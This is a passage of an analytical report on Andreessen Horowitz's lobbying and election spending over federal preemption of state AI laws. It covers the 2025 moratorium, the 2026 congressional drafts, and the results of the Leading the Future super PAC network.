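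The claim that a16z originated the moratorium rests on an unnamed lobbyist, who told Obsolete that the provision was a "fluke" that came from a16z and not from the largest technology companies. According to the lobbyist, the big companies all wanted a ban but thought it greedy to ask for one, while the less experienced venture firm took the approach of "let's just ask for exactly what we want". An unnamed political consultant who was advising the moratorium's opponents agreed that a16z and Meta were the most aggressive, but told Obsolete that the provision began as a coordinated effort by technology companies facing bills in several states. a16z did not answer Obsolete's request for comment.

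On-the-record statements support a smaller role for a16z. Van Beek, who was working for the other side, said that a16z and other technology lobbyists were "certainly pushing" preemption. Thierer said that he had floated the idea in 2024 but had written none of the bill's language, according to R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. The written comments on the White House's AI action plan also count somewhat against the lobbyist's story. OpenAI, Google and Meta all asked for some form of preemption, as a16z did, but the specific proposal for a "moratorium" came from TechNet, a trade group whose members include those three companies. TechNet's proposal covered only state laws about developing the most advanced models, and only until national standards existed.

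Private conversations could still have mattered more than the filings. Bloomberg Government noted that companies largely left the public lobbying to trade associations, so few letters would be likely to carry a16z's name. In its *State AI Moratorium Letter* (2025) to the Senate majority leader, the National Venture Capital Association expressed "strong support" for a ten-year pause on "all" state and local AI regulation. The letter is evidence of what the venture capital industry wanted, but its position went beyond the limits in a16z's own papers. The available record shows that a16z supported the ban early and forcefully, but doesn't prove that a16z wrote it.

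### Another attempt in Congress, then an executive order

Supporters of preemption soon tried again. In September 2025 Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a stand-alone bill with a temporary moratorium on certain state laws. Cruz included preemption in a legislative framework the same month. By November Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill, with Trump's backing, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank that opposed the plan. The defense bill was attractive because Congress passes one every year. This attempt also failed, and the year ended without a federal AI law.

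On December 11, 2025, Trump tried to get part of the same result without Congress by signing an executive order. It gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The Commerce Department was to identify objectionable laws and set conditions on states' access to federal broadband money, which revived Cruz's method from June. The order left alone state laws on children and on state governments' own use of AI, according to Fenwick's *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States* (2025). Both had been among the disputed issues in the summer.

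An executive order cannot override a state law; only a federal statute, a valid regulation under one, or the Constitution can. The administration therefore has to persuade judges that particular state laws are already invalid, and Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* called its legal theories powerful in the abstract but fragile or untested. A court must also take the laws one at a time, a difficulty the task force shares with a16z's dormant Commerce Clause argument. The threat to funding may have more effect, because a governor can decide that a bill isn't worth losing the money before any judge has ruled.

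Insurance Journal (2025) described the order as the culmination of months of lobbying by AI companies, led by OpenAI and Google, and by a16z. The following Wednesday, the firm offered Congress its own ideas for a federal law, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*. Two months later Birnbaum and Seddiq, citing current and former aides, wrote that a16z had become the first outside call for senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides who were weighing moves on AI. Their report is better evidence of the firm's access than anything on record about the moratorium, but it does not show that officials followed the firm's advice.

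### The drafts of 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a short framework asking it to preempt state law. a16z welcomed the framework, and McCune said in the firm's *Catching Up on the Current Moment* that the debate now had "more meat on the bone".

A bipartisan draft followed on June 4. Obernolte wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had attacked the 2025 moratorium as "blanket immunity" for technology companies. Their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026). It would also have given a permanent legal basis to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would write voluntary standards and guidelines. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill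 to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the draft ran to 269 pages and had two more sponsors from each party.

Of all the federal proposals, this one most closely followed a16z's distinction between development and use. It left out the automated decisions and everyday uses that had made the 2025 text so broad. The three-year limit also partly answers the problem with Obernolte's earlier argument, since companies that blocked a federal law would face the states again when the ban expired. But three years is a long time in AI, and voluntary standards would have done little to replace the safety duties that states had to suspend. Axios noted that the White House, for its part, had been skeptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies.

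By December the leading proposals in Congress had moved away from preemption. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much like the federal licensing that Perault and McCune had opposed earlier in the year. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a developer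 could have a federal regulator and still have to meet stricter rules in California or New York.

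## What did a16z spend, and what did the money achieve?

a16z spent about $3.5 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and its two founders gave $50 million to Leading the Future, an election group that wants one national AI law. The firm won unusual access to the White House, and its lobbyists probably helped to weaken at least one state bill. The election spending achieved much less.

### Federal lobbying

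The firm spent $950,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.7 million in 2024, according to Axios (2025). TechCrunch put the 2024 figure at $1.8 million and reported in August 2025 that the firm had disclosed $1.49 million so far that year. The firm then spent $1.3 million in the third quarter, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*. The Revolving Door Project puts the 2023–2025 total at $6.24 million, which implies about $3.5 million for 2025.

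The table compares a16z with five other companies. The others' 2025 figures come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, except Anthropic's, which comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The early 2026 figures come from the Revolving Door Project for a16z and from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) for the rest.

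| Company | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $7.1 million |
| Amazon | $17.89 million | $4.4 million |
| Google (Alphabet) | $13.10 million | $2.9 million |
| a16z | about $3.5 million | $660,000 |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.6 million |
| OpenAI | nearly $3 million | $1.0 million |

a16z outspent Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but both had overtaken it by early 2026. Meta spent more than seven times as much as a16z in 2025.

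These totals cover much more than AI. Companies must disclose which issues they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each. In the third quarter of 2025, a16z's list included digital assets, tax, financial technology and the annual defense bill as well as AI. Congress.wiki, which ranks lobbying clients by issue, divides each filing's total equally among the issues listed. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counts lobbyists instead of dollars and finds that more than 3,500, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI issues in 2025. a16z's spending rose sharply after the Senate struck the moratorium, but the reason could as easily have been cryptocurrency, in which the firm also invests heavily.

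The firm's access to the White House is better documented than its AI budget. A former White House official told Bloomberg that Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist, could veto any proposal on AI, according to the Revolving Door Project. Bloomberg also reported that a16z influenced the content of the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. Lobbying fees can't explain all of this influence, since Meta spent far more. Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, advised the White House on AI until June 2026. Andreessen gave $4.5 million to a pro-Trump super PAC in the 2024 campaign, and said in December 2024 that he was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, helping with hiring and policy. Trump's advisers already disliked AI regulation, so the firm may often have been lobbying people who agreed with it.

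### Lobbying in the states

While a16z asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, it kept fighting individual bills in the states. The Revolving Door Project found that in California it paid the lobbying firm Axiom Advisors $129,750 in 2023 and 2024 to oppose SB 1047, and has paid the firm $360,000 since 2025. The later work included opposing SB 53, the disclosure law for large developers, and AB 1018, on automated decisions. Axiom also lobbied against AB 412, on copyright and training data, and AB 1064, on children's safety. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, but SB 53 became law.

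a16z also belongs to the American Innovators Network, a coalition founded in 2025 that lobbies against state AI laws. In early 2026 the coalition paid a Washington lobbying firm $10,000 to seek federal preemption as well.

In New York, a16z lobbied on the RAISE Act with its own staff and paid an outside firm another $50,000. According to the Revolving Door Project, legislators narrowed the act significantly after lobbying by a16z, OpenAI and other technology companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. The timing suggests that the lobbying worked, but it's unclear which company's lobbying made the difference. The result still fell short of a16z's goal, which was for states to pass no laws on model development.

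The groups that a16z supports don't always agree. In 2026 the American Innovators Network criticized SB 315, an Illinois bill similar to the RAISE Act, while an affiliate of Leading the Future endorsed it. Ian Krietzberg of the news outlet Puck suggested that a16z was hedging its bets. Leading the Future has other large donors, so a16z may not control its positions.

### How Leading the Future works

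Leading the Future launched on August 25, 2025, eight weeks after the Senate vote, and announced that it had $100 million. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025) named a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna and the AI search company Perplexity among its early backers. The investors Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor, and Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the software company Palantir, also contributed.

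Its center is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. This super PAC funds two others, American Mission, which supports Republican candidates, and Think Big, which supports Democratic ones. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, advertises on issues. In November 2025 the nonprofit began a $10 million campaign for "a uniform national approach to AI", according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*.

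The founders copied this structure from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network (Moore, 2025, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*). They hired Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's spokesman, to run the new group with Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant. Fairshake spends modest sums on many candidates who are likely to win anyway, which rewards friendly politicians and gives it a high win rate. It also spends heavily against a few opponents to make other politicians fear the same treatment. In 2024 it claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat.

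### What became of the $100 million?

Reported donations account for at least three-quarters of the announced sum. Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $50.8 million in 2025, including $12.5 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported another $25 million from the two men. That brings the reported total to about $76 million, $50 million of it from a16z's founders. The true total may be higher, because other donors may also have given in 2026. In June, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) put the total at over $100 million, without a breakdown.

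If the group did fall short, a withdrawn donation may be the reason. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Brockman withdrew $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested. But the announced figure may also have included pledges to the nonprofit arm, which would not appear in the super PACs' filings.

The Revolving Door Project lists $25 million from Andreessen and $50 million from a16z to Leading the Future, but these figures probably overlap. A New York Times analysis, summarized in Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*, found that the firm and its founders had given a total of $115.5 million to federal political groups by May 2026. Of this, $47.5 million went to the crypto super PAC Fairshake, $12 million to Trump's super PAC MAGA Inc. and $900,000 to the Republican National Committee. That leaves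 about $55 million, which is enough for a $50 million gift to Leading the Future but not for $75 million. AI therefore accounts for less than half of the firm's political giving, and crypto for nearly as much.

Leading the Future's spending is harder to trace. Hashim and Irwin reported that the network had spent only $28.4 million on races by mid-October, and it finished the election with just over $20 million. Some of the rest went to state politics, including a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported. The Intercept found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this violates disclosure rules. Those payments may include advertising already counted in the $28.4 million, so the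 two figures can't be added.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act. The group spent $8.2 million against him when he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June 2026.

Public First, a rival network heavily backed by the AI company Anthropic, spent about $15 million in support of Bores, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives $21.3 million for both networks, which would put Public First's share nearer $13 million. By either figure, more of this money supported Bores than opposed him, so his loss is weak evidence that the attacks decided the race, though he might have won without them.

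Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing a supporter of strict AI rules, but the candidate it got instead, Lasher, also supports them. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios. In October he called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, whereas Leading the Future wants a lenient federal law.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argues that the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. That is plausible, but Public First's millions could also explain his rise. When asked about the result, Vlasto did not claim credit. He said Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

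The group may have cared less about this seat than about other politicians who were watching. Before the primary, Molly White, who tracks the technology industry's election spending, told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but that the super PACs wanted to send a message to other candidates. Lasher evidently wasn't frightened. Neither was Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won. But if the threat did work on others, the main result would be bills that legislators never introduced, which nobody can count.

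### The November elections

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, largely in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of direct spending by the two AI networks had gone to contested general election races.

Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a close race was the $4.8 million that two linked super PACs spent supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races also lost, Stan reports, citing a count by Fortune.

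Fairshake's win rate is a misleading measure of its influence over voters, because most of its candidates were already favored to win. A spokesman said that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92 percent. But according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Sherrod Brown won his race to return to the Senate even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him.

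Even a victory in a contested primary may have little to do with AI. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, and he won the nomination. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI.

The losses are also hard to interpret. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so some of these Republicans would probably have lost regardless of AI money. The day after the election, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted nine defeats for the crypto and AI super PACs in the twelve competitive races called by then. But less than a third of the $250 million was AI money, and that included Public First's spending as well as Leading the Future's. The count is therefore better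 evidence about crypto than about a16z's AI campaign.

Leading the Future describes its goal as long-term. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said in July that it was "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", as quoted in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Spending on safe candidates would then make sense if they later vote the group's way, which the new Congress has not yet had a chance to do. But the group has not always chosen reliable allies. It spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Public First, which had its own reasons to play down the result because it also lost its most expensive race, called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

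### Donors and opponents

Some of Leading the Future's donors, and some people whose companies it was meant to help, have lost faith in it. The group received no donations in the third quarter of 2026. Conway regrets donating, according to his aide Jay Carney. Conway had already broken with Fairshake in 2024 because it attacked Brown, a fellow Democrat. In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

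The group's spending also provoked organized opposition from Public First, a network launched a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. Both networks support some safeguards, including protections for children, and differ most over whether federal law should override state law, according to a CNBC article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm on the condition that the money not be used for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to one of Public First's super PACs.

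At the end of June 2026, the safety groups still looked outmatched. Public First's three super PACs and a newer one, Guardrails Alliance, held a combined $2.5 million or so, while Leading the Future had $31.5 million. But by mid-October, Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported, and another new group, Tomorrow Together, had announced $4 million in spending. Public First had given a further $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047.
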